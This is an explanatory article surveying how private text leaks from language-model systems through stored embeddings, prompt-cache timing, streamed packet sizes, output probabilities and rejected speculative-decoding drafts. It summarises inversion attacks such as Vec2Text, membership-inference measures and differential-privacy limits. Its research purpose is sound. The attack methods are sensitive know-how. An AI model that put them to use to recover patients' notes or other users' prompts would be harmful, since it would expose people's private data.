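# Side-channel leakage from language-model embeddings and measurable model behaviour

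## What embeddings, caches and side channels are

A side channel is a quantity that a system exposes for another purpose but that also carries information about hidden data. The classic cases come from cryptography, where attackers recovered secret keys by measuring a chip's power use or how long a calculation took. Systems that run on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) have their own side channels. They store texts as lists of numbers, respond faster when they can reuse earlier work, send answers over the network in packets of varying size, and compute a probability for each word they might write. The stored numbers, response times, packet sizes and probabilities all depend on text that someone may want to keep private.

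### One document, from storage to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first fetching stored documents and placing them in the model's prompt. According to Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a research team at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020, largely to stop models from making up answers about things their training data did not cover. Suppose a hospital builds such a system for its staff and adds a patient's discharge letter to it.

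Software first cuts the letter into chunks, each a run of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. A model called an encoder then computes one embedding per chunk. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, also called a vector, and the encoder is trained to give similar texts nearby vectors. By default, OpenAI's smaller current encoder returns 1,536 numbers and its larger one 3,072, whether the input is a five-word sentence or a passage of 8,192 tokens, the maximum for both. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) note in *Embedding Inference Attack* that people often assume embeddings are safe to expose because they see only decimals when they look at one.

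The hospital keeps the vectors in a vector database, a store of embeddings searched by similarity, with an index that links each vector to its chunk. If the chunks are stored beside the vectors in readable form, a thief who copies the database already has the letter. Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. It matters only when an outsider gets the vectors but not the text, for example because the hospital sends only vectors to a rented search service.

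Now a nurse asks which blood thinner the patient went home on. The same encoder embeds the question, and the database looks for the chunks whose vectors point in most nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and because the division cancels the lengths, only direction counts. The database returns the best few chunks, sometimes after a second model, a reranker, has narrowed a list of perhaps fifty down to three or five.

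If the application shows its sources, an outsider can also observe this retrieved set. Raelijohn and colleagues could identify which of several known encoders a system was running using only the returned documents, without their scores or ranks. This is useful to an attacker because inversion methods such as Vec2Text need to query the encoder. The nurse's question has also become a vector, and a question about an illness can be more sensitive than the document that answers it.

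The application next assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. Before the language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. A prefix cache stores these results for the opening of a prompt, and the system reuses them when a later prompt opens with the same tokens. The match must be exact from the first token, so if a word near the top changes, the saved results for everything after it can't be reused. OpenAI also requires an opening of at least 1,024 tokens for its recent models.

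A cache hit shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* puts the reduction at up to 80%. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) divides the delay into the trip through the network and the service's gateway, the wait behind other requests, and the computation itself. A cache hit shortens the computation. The trip and the wait vary for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so they are noise to an outside observer. A quick response is therefore evidence that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening, but the evidence is weaker when the service is noisier. Testing a guess at someone's prompt also puts that guess into the cache, so a second try with the same guess comes back quickly whether or not the guess was right.

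An observer may not need to time responses to detect a cache hit. Services often report how many tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens cost less. OpenAI's announcement of prompt caching included a sample record with 2,006 prompt tokens, 1,920 of them cached. The company's documentation now uses the term "cache-hit probing" for submitting candidate prompts to find out whether matching content was already cached.

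Finally, the model writes its answer token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some services return the logarithms of these output probabilities to the customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this as one way some customers can have more access than others. The loss on a token measures how poorly the model predicted it. It is minus the natural logarithm of the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

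If the service streams the answer, it sends the tokens in encrypted packets as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but not the packets' arrival times or, unless the service takes extra steps, their sizes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) used the sequence of packet sizes and gaps between packets to classify the topic of the user's prompt. The gaps can also carry information because of speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a faster process draft tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that the acceptance rate depends on how predictable the text is, so predictable passages tend to come faster.

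### What makes something a side channel

We can specify any of these cases by stating what is secret, what the observer sees, what access the observer needs to see it, and what the observer could have guessed without seeing it.

| What the observer sees | What may be secret | Access it takes | What one could guess anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored vector | The text of the chunk | A copy of the vectors, and usually use of the encoder | The general subject, from knowing whose database it is |
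| Retrieved set | Which documents the store holds, which encoder it uses | An ordinary user's account | Whatever is public about the collection |
| Time to first token, cached-token count | Whether someone sent a prompt with this opening | An account that shares a cache with the other user | How common the opening is |
| Packet sizes and gaps | The topic or wording of a conversation | A place on the network between user and service | How often people raise the topic |
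| Output probabilities | Whether a text was in the training data | A service that returns them, or a copy of the model | How predictable the text is to a model that never saw it |

The last column is the easiest to neglect. Inferring from a vector that a cardiology letter mentions the heart doesn't show leakage, because anyone who knows the type of letter could guess that. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same comparison to define a privacy side channel as a system component that lets an attacker learn significantly more than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. One of its examples is a filter meant to protect privacy by stopping a model from reproducing its training data. When the filter blocks an answer, the person asking learns that the text was in the training set. The researchers used such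 a filter to extract private cryptographic keys from a training set, and their method works even for keys the model has not memorised.

Under the stricter definition in NIST's glossary, a *side channel* involves inferring a secret from the "non-functional characteristics" of a program, such as its execution time or memory use, or from indirect effects such as power consumption. Response times fit this definition well, but embeddings do not, because they are an encoder's intended output. An embedding is a side channel only in the wider sense that whoever stored it or passed it on did not mean to disclose the text. The wider sense is the useful one for privacy, because people whose text leaks have no reason to care whether it leaked through an intended output.

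The secrets are stored documents, other users' prompts, and training data. The discharge letter could be all three in turn. It begins as a stored document, and when the system retrieves it to answer the nurse's question, its text becomes part of a prompt. The intermediate results may then stay in a prefix cache for a while (OpenAI's default minimum for its recent models is 30 minutes). If the hospital later trains a model on its letters, the letter becomes training data, and deleting it from the database will not remove its influence from the model.

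This matters for reading the literature on membership inference, a term used both for testing whether a text was in a training set and for testing whether it was in a document store. A chatbot that answers correctly about the letter may have just retrieved it from the document store or may have learned it in training, and an experiment that cannot distinguish the two shows little about either.

### How to read the numbers

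For reconstructed text the bluntest measure is exact match, the share of texts reconstructed word for word under the study's matching rule. The rule needs checking, since one study may ignore capitals and punctuation where another does not. BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation, gives partial credit. It takes the share of single words in the reconstruction that also occur in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

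BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. Studies usually multiply the result by 100.

If a reconstruction of "the patient was given 40 mg of the drug on monday" has 80 in place of 40, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8, and BLEU is about 70. Exact match is zero. Neither score is much use for judging the harm, because this reconstruction gets the one clinically important fact wrong, while one with an error only in "monday" would have revealed the dose. Some studies also report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. Unlike BLEU, this gives a good paraphrase a high score, but a cosine of 0.8 means little unless one knows what two unrelated texts score under the same encoder.

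A typical membership test gives each candidate text a score and flags those above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of real members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that, given one random member and one random non-member, the test gives the member the higher score. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

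Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that averages of this sort hide whether a test can reliably identify members. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, held back another 25,000, and tried a simple test that labels a picture a member if its loss is low. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. Its overall accuracy came from recognising non-members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members found when the test flags very few non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the low-loss test found 0% of the members.

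Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate has become the standard for privacy audits, and *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gives 0.1% as its example of a low false-positive rate. At chance level, when a test flags at random, its true-positive rate equals its false-positive rate.

Even a respectable result on this measure can mislead, because members are usually rare among the texts an attacker might try. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of a training set of hospital patients in an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. Take 10,000 candidates of whom 1%, or 100, are members. A test with a 10% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 10 of the members and 99 of the 9,900 others. It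 raises 109 alarms and is right in 10 of them, about 9%. In general the share of correct alarms is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

with p the share of members among the candidates, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Many experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, and there the very same test would be right in 91% of its alarms. Nine percent is still nine times better than picking at random, which may satisfy an attacker who has some other way to check. It would be a poor basis for telling anyone that their record was in the data.

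Timing studies often report an advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If hits and misses are equally likely, an advantage of 0.5 means guessing correctly 75% of the time. Cache audits tend to report a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large between two sets of response times if the cache had no effect. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) required a p-value below 10⁻⁸ because network delays are noisy. A tiny p-value is good evidence that a difference exists, but it does not measure how large the difference is or how much text anyone could recover with it.

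### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers all attackers who fit its assumptions, but no others. Controlled experiments, including those with known training data, can check each guess against the truth, but only for the set-up tested. Observations of a live service show what leaked there on the days of measurement, and black-box tests show what an ordinary user could learn, but in both cases researchers must infer the causes inside the system. A test of a defence is most informative against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes the method to suit it. Laboratory results do not always carry over to live services. In laboratory deployments, an attacker can detect a cache hit because it shortens the wait for requests queued behind it. When Sun and Xiao looked for the underlying effect in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, they could not even tell from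 their own requests whether a neighbouring request carried 64 tokens or a very long prompt.

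## Theoretical limits on what a vector or a measurement can reveal

### Counting bits

Nobody can reliably recover a text from a vector if there are more possible texts than possible vectors. Both can be measured in bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs at most about 480 bits. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* compares such a text with a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, which can hold 24,576 bits. If the database keeps only one bit per number, such as its sign, the vector can hold 768 bits.

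In general, a vector of d numbers at b bits each has room for at most

d × b / log₂ V

random tokens from a vocabulary of size V. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use this formula as their upper limit. For the one-bit vector it gives 51 tokens, and beyond that point the odds collapse. A text of 60 random tokens needs about 898 bits, which is 130 more than the vector has, so even a perfect attacker would reconstruct it with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹³⁰.

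| Tokens in the text | Bits needed at most | Room per token, 32 bits per number | Room per token, 1 bit per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 479 | 768 | 24 |
| 128 | 1,916 | 192 | 6 |
| 512 | 7,663 | 48 | 1.5 |
| 8,192 | 122,600 | 3 | 0.09 |

Ordinary prose needs far less than 15 bits per token, because much of it is predictable. If a token carries 4 bits (a round figure for illustration), the full-precision vector can hold 6,144 tokens and the one-bit version 192. Kuratov and colleagues observed the effect of predictability by searching, separately for each text, for a single input vector that would make an unmodified language model write out that text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of novels, but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

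Longer texts become harder to recover from their embeddings well before they contain as much information as the vector can hold. Many encoders average their token vectors into one, so changing one token's vector moves the average a fiftieth as far in a text of 500 tokens as in a text of ten. An attacker then has to distinguish between candidate texts whose embeddings are very close together, and rounding can make those embeddings identical. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), the share of texts recovered exactly from an OpenAI encoder's embeddings fell from 61% for texts of about 32 tokens to 8% for texts of about 81, though texts of either length contain far less information than the vector can hold.

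A vector can have room for information that it doesn't contain. An encoder could write a topic number into the first position and zeros everywhere else, and its vector would still have room for 24,576 bits. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of this room some small models use. He froze each model, took its vector for a 512-token text and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from that vector. The vectors in one set of models had 1,024 numbers, enough to hold 16,384 bits even at 16 bits each. A 512-token text from his 8,000-token vocabulary needs at most about 6,600 bits. The second network got 5.5% of the tokens right from a model trained for retrieval, compared with 4.7% from an untrained model and 77% from a model trained specifically to reproduce its input.

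The 5.5% is a lower bound on what those vectors contain. Badger's network had to produce the text in one attempt, and he capped its training at roughly 24 hours on a current high-end processor. A single attempt can miss much of what a vector contains. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, the first guess at 32-token texts was never exactly right, but repeated correction and search raised the exact-match rate to 92%. Still, the 77% shows that Badger's method recovers a lot of information when it is present.

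### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. It is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H, the entropy, is the uncertainty in bits. Suppose the dose in the discharge letter is equally likely to be any of eight values, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A vector that shows only whether the dose is in the upper or lower half leaves four values, or 2 bits. Its mutual information with the dose is 1 bit.

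By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about the original. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). In the hospital's case, the chain runs from letter to vector to rounded vector to the attacker's reconstruction, so no later step can restore what the rounding removed, however much computing power the attacker has. This holds only along a single chain, and an attacker who finds the unrounded vector in an old backup can bypass the rounding.

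The inequality also helps identify defences that only appear to protect the prompt. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, study a phone that runs the first layers of a language model and sends the intermediate numbers to a cloud server. They prove that a fixed, one-to-one change to those numbers removes no information about the prompt, because someone could undo it. When they trained a defence of this type against an attacking network, the share of tokens that network recovered dropped to about 50%. A new network trained on the same protected numbers recovered more than 85%.

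They also turn mutual information into a limit on exact reconstruction. If all prompts of n tokens are equally likely, any attack succeeds with probability at most

(I + 1) / (n log₂ V).

If a vector reveals 100 bits about a random 32-token text, the limit on the chance of reconstructing the text exactly is 101/479, or 21%. The limit is this high because mutual information is an average. A system that leaks a fifth of its texts completely and nothing about the rest would come close to it, while one that leaks 100 bits of every text would almost never allow an exact reconstruction. Real prompts are not equally likely, so an attacker who can guess most of a standard letter needs few bits to complete it.

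Noorbakhsh and colleagues protect each token by passing its numbers through a narrower layer, which limits the information they can carry, by the same counting as before. The narrowest layer they tried had 256 numbers. Even at one bit each, these could carry 256 bits, far more than the 15 that identify a token. The limit is therefore too loose to explain the protection they measured, which must come from how they trained the layer.

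### Different prompts, different hidden states

A 2025 theorem seems to settle whether the information is there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which the numbers computed at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Those numbers are the token's hidden state. The theorem concerns the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, r(s; θ), where s is the prompt and θ the model's parameters. It assumes that

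- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite;
- every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy;
- the initial parameters come at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, no two prompts share a last-token state, meaning that s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ). A function with this property is called injective.

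For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which a random point has no chance of hitting. The proof rules out the first case by constructing a parameter setting that separates the two prompts. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, random initial parameters avoid all of these sets at once. A gradient step cannot collapse a region of positive volume onto such a set, so training does not create collisions either. The researchers found no collisions in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts.

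Nikolaou and colleagues also tested an algorithm for recovering prompts. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens given to the small model GPT-2, it reconstructed every token, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position, which an attacker might get from a leaked prefix cache but not from a vector database. With all the states, an attacker can find the first token by trying every token in the vocabulary, then find the second the same way, and so on. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that takes at most 640,000 trials. With only the last state, trying every possible prompt would take about 10⁹⁰ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

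Stored embeddings often differ from the last-token state that the theorem covers. Many encoders average the vectors of all tokens, and different sets of vectors can have the same average, just as 1 and 3 have the same mean as 2 and 2. Many also let each token's numbers depend on later tokens, which the theorem's decoder-only design does not allow. Databases often scale vectors to length one, which makes any two states that point in the same direction identical. These differences don't show that collisions are common. A similar proof might work for averaging, which is a smooth operation, but it would be a different theorem. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) found no identical pairs among averaged embeddings of sampled DNA sequences, though the researchers warn that this neither establishes injectivity nor shows that anyone could invert the embeddings in practice.

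Rounding is the clearest departure from smoothness. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions among his sampled prompts at 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. He also shows that rounding is certain to keep a set of texts distinct if the rounding step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two of their vectors and d is the number of dimensions. Rounding moves each number by at most half a step, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d half-steps, and two vectors cannot meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. Nikolaou and colleagues report no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's weights, not the states it produced.

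The theorem treats hidden states as real numbers, and a single real number, with its endless decimals, has room for any text, but computers round numbers to finite precision. Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each the counting formula gives room for about 3,860 random tokens from its vocabulary of roughly 128,000. The model accepts much longer prompts, so some of them must share a state. These collisions probably involve nonsense strings that nobody would type, so they matter little for privacy, but they show that the theorem's "with probability one" describes an idealised model without rounding.

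When different texts have distinct vectors, an attacker who can query the encoder can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target vector. An exact match is strong evidence that the guess was right, but the attacker must first come up with the right text.

### Noise in repeated measurements

Response times raise a different problem, because an attacker can often measure more than once. Suppose each measurement is a fixed delay plus fresh, independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements then has standard deviation

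σ / √n.

Suppose a cache hit saves 20 milliseconds and the noise has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. An attacker who knows the typical delay for hits and for misses can put a threshold halfway between them. If the noise is normally distributed, a single measurement gives the wrong answer 46% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the error to 16%, and averaging 400 reduces it to about 2%. Halving the noise in the average takes four times as many measurements, so a defender who doubles the random delay quadruples the number of measurements the attacker needs but doesn't stop the attack.

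The independence assumption matters a lot. If a slow network route accounts for 4% of the noise variance and affects all the measurements alike, the standard deviation of the average never drops below 20 milliseconds, and the attacker is still wrong about 31% of the time. The calculation also assumes a fixed delay, but sending a test prompt puts it in the cache, so an attacker can't simply send it 400 times and average the results.

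Averaging does not remove noise that was added only once, when the vector was stored. If the hospital stores v + z, where v is the true embedding and z a random vector, every copy contains the same z, and averaging a thousand copies gives v + z again. The protection weakens if the system draws new noise each time it returns the vector, or if it stores the same letter several times with separate noise. Noise that cannot be averaged out may still not protect the text. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), a trained denoiser recovered text from noisy embeddings. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the denoiser relies on what it has learned about where the embeddings of real texts tend to lie and adds no information about the particular text.

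### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change what a randomised procedure outputs. Let M be the procedure, for example training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be the set of outputs for which a membership test flags the record. The probability of landing in S is then the true-positive rate if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate if it was not. Therefore

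TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the members. If 1% of the candidates are members, at most about 2.7% of those the test flags can be members. These limits hold whatever the attacker knows and however much computing power is available.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is 2,981, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the bound on the true-positive rate exceeds 100% and restricts nothing. The unit of protection also matters. If ε = 1 applies to each letter and a patient has five letters in the data, the factor for the patient is e⁵, or 148, and the cap rises from 0.27% to 14.8%. The ε values of separate releases add up in the same way, which accounts for an attacker's ability to average away fresh noise. Many practical systems use a looser version of the guarantee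 that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. A guarantee about training does not cover a document store that the same chatbot searches.

### Rejected drafts can reveal what the answer does not

All these limits depend on counting everything the observer sees. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a system's designers can miss part of it. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large model in the cloud sees only the question. The two use speculative decoding, in which the small model drafts text and the cloud model checks it. If the user asks whether a $5,000 transfer is possible, the small model might draft a sentence that includes the account balance from a bank statement. The cloud model, which has never seen the statement, rejects the draft and writes that the answer depends on the balance. The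 final answer doesn't reveal the balance, but the cloud service has already received it in the draft.

Their proposition is that the answer can be completely independent of the private document while the messages reveal all of it. The proof needs only one secret bit. If the bit is 0, the small model drafts the token a₀, and if it is 1, the token a₁. The cloud model always rejects both and writes b. The user sees b either way, and the cloud service learns the bit. In the notation above, with X the private document, T everything the cloud service sees, V the material the user agreed to share and Y the answer,

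I(X; T | V, Y) = H(X).

This proves only that such a pair of models exists, so the researchers also tested real ones, a local model with 0.5 billion parameters and a cloud model with 7 billion. They planted a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asked for the code in half of them. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions where they asked for it, all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. This happened in none of the sessions when the cloud model worked alone. In the 48 sessions with other questions, the full code never reached the cloud. Because the sample is small, the true rate when the code is requested could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 23%, and this excludes sessions that exposed only some of the digits.

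Yuan and colleagues propose a protocol in which the device sends the cloud only the opening of the answer the user will see. They prove that the content of the messages then reveals nothing beyond the shared material and the answer, though the proof doesn't cover timing. They can also limit what the answer reveals by setting a budget in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats still allows a 34% chance of guessing it, compared with one in a million without any leak. Holding the chance to 0.1% would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

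## Experiments on embeddings from a known encoder

A stored vector has many times the capacity needed to hold a short text, according to the counting formula. Inversion experiments measure how much of the text an attacker can recover from the vector. In the usual set-up, the attacker has copied vectors but not their texts, knows which encoder produced them and can send new texts to that encoder. This is realistic because many databases use the same few encoders, which anyone can rent or download. Raelijohn and colleagues reviewed the main inversion methods and found that all of them need either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts paired with their vectors.

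### Bags of words and one-pass decoders

According to *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), Song and Raghunathan's *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) recovered more than half of a text's words from its embedding, but not their order. Such an unordered collection is called a bag of words. For the hospital's discharge letter, it might contain "stop", "start", "aspirin" and "warfarin" without showing which drug the patient should stop.

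Three years later, Li and colleagues trained a language model to write out whole sentences. Their Generative Embedding Inversion Attack (GEIA) gives the model the embedding in place of a first word and trains it to continue with the original text, using about 100,000 texts and their embeddings. The model receives the correct earlier words during training but must use its own during an attack, so an early mistake can lead to errors in later words.

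*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* tested both approaches on embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages, and neither recovered any passage exactly. The bag-of-words method scored 51 out of 100 on token F1, which measures the overlap between two texts' tokens regardless of order, and the GEIA-style decoder scored 47. The decoder's BLEU score was 1.0 out of 100, so hardly any of its phrases matched the original.

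### How Vec2Text corrects its guesses

The same paper introduced Vec2Text, which also begins with a one-pass guess but then checks and corrects it. For their main experiment, the Cornell researchers embedded 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens, with GTR, an open encoder that returns 768 numbers. They trained a first model to write a passage from its embedding. Its guesses on new passages had a BLEU score of 31.9, far above GEIA's.

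The attacker then embeds the guess and subtracts the result, ê, from the stolen embedding, e. The difference e − ê gives the direction of the guess's error in embedding space. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, their difference and the text of the guess, and writes a new version. It learned which changes in wording go with which differences by training on first guesses paired with the true passages. The attacker embeds the new version and repeats the procedure, up to 50 times in these experiments.

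The paper's example is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country, but the birth date was 11 August 1974, the town was Erlangen and the profession was just "an artist". Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. The second guess had the right year and profession (painter and glass artist), but the day was 18 August and the town was "Egeland". The third had every fact right and lacked only a comma after "August", which the fourth included. The second and third both had a similarity of 0.99, so a reconstruction can come very close to the target embedding and still have important details wrong.

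Sequence-level beam search extends the method from a single guess to several, up to eight in these experiments. In each round, the corrector generates new versions of every guess, and the attacker embeds them all and keeps those closest to the target for the next round. With eight versions of each of eight guesses, 50 rounds take at most 3,200 encoder queries per text. After 50 rounds, the exact-match rate on 32-token passages was 40.6% without beam search and 92.0% with it.

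Checking guesses against the encoder matters even more. In a separate run without the search, a corrector that never received the embedding of its own guess got 4.2% of the passages exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the usual corrector. The first guess hardly matters, since after 20 rounds the method got 50.0% right when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the first model's guess.

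The researchers also attacked ada-002, an older OpenAI encoder, using web passages from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection. Even with the search, the exact-match rate fell from 60.9% at about 32 tokens to 8.0% at about 81. Some decline is inevitable because a longer text has more tokens to get right. If each token had the same independent chance of being right, a 60.9% success rate at 32 tokens would imply a 98.5% chance per token, and about 28% of the 81-token texts would be recovered exactly. The observed 8.0% implies a 96.9% chance per token, so the error rate is twice as high as at 32 tokens. The longer reconstructions were still close to the originals, with a token F1 of 84.

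In both experiments, the test passages came from the same collection as the training passages. On other collections, scores mostly fell as texts got longer. BLEU was 95.5 for Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, and the attack recovered 66% of them exactly. BLEU was 32.7 for Wikipedia passages of about 95 tokens and 14.5 for news texts of 128 tokens.

Preparing the attack takes little money or computing power. At 2023 prices, embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each with ada-002 cost $35, and training the slowest model took about two days on four GPUs. An attacker who can query the encoder can train on public texts, so only the vectors need to leak.

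The test closest to the hospital's situation used clinical notes from the MIMIC-III database, cut to 32 tokens. MIMIC-III contains no real names, so the researchers used a version with fake names inserted and kept only notes with at least one. Although trained only on Wikipedia, Vec2Text recovered 89.2% of full names from GTR embeddings, compared with 10.8% for its first guess alone. It recovered 26.0% of the notes word for word. Among medical terms, it did best on general words such as "arrived" and worst on specific ones such as "hypoxic". In a note about an infant on a ventilator, it changed the surname Arntson to Arpson. That counts as a miss under exact matching, but anyone with a list of the hospital's patients and staff could correct it.

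### What the replication confirmed

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated each of the main tests on 1,000 texts. They used the models that the Cornell researchers had released instead of training their own, so they checked only the evaluation.

| Test | Exact match, original | Exact match, replication |
|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens, 50 rounds | 40.6% | 59.1% |
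| GTR, 32 tokens, 50 rounds with search | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| ada-002, about 32 tokens, 50 rounds with search | 60.9% | 4.8% (different model) |
| ada-002, about 81 tokens, 50 rounds with search | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Seputis and colleagues reproduced the 92% and 8% results. The rate without search is less certain, since the original paper gives 40.6% in one place and 52.0% in another. The 60.9% result remains unconfirmed because the Cornell researchers never released the model that produced it, which was trained on texts of at most 32 tokens. Seputis and colleagues instead used the model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens.

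That substitute model did worse on 32-token texts than on 81-token ones, although shorter texts leave less to recover, so the weakness must lie in the trained model and not in the embeddings. When Seputis and colleagues varied text length, the GTR and ada-002 models each did best near the maximum length they had trained on. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the same ada-002 model reached a BLEU score of 95.1 on the 16-token Quora questions. Those questions are complete sentences, whereas the 32-token passages are cut off at the token limit, and the model would rarely have seen such truncated text in training. This may explain the gap, but the study did not test it.

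The replication scored lower than the original on several other collections. Its BLEU score was 14.7 instead of 32.7 on the longer Wikipedia passages, and 8.6 instead of 22.8 on biomedical texts. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original tests used other versions of the model, and they found that some of those tests had used as few as 90 texts.

They also tried to recover passwords from a 2015 leak, embedding 1,000 at each of three strengths, each one separately. The ada-002 model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR model recovered none. Since a password has little meaning, the ada-002 embeddings must preserve much of the spelling as well as meaning.

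The practical risk is harder to judge. The study has no baseline for an attacker without the embeddings, and many easy passwords appear on public lists. Someone with such a list could embed every entry and look for a match, which would probably work better than Vec2Text. A password in a stored document also tends to have other text around it, which this test left out.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

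Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original text after they ignored capitalization and stripped whitespace.

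| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts are instructions to a chatbot, not clinical notes. Each contains a word such as "symptom" or "hospital", and some begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". They may have been the easiest to recover because their phrasing is predictable, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

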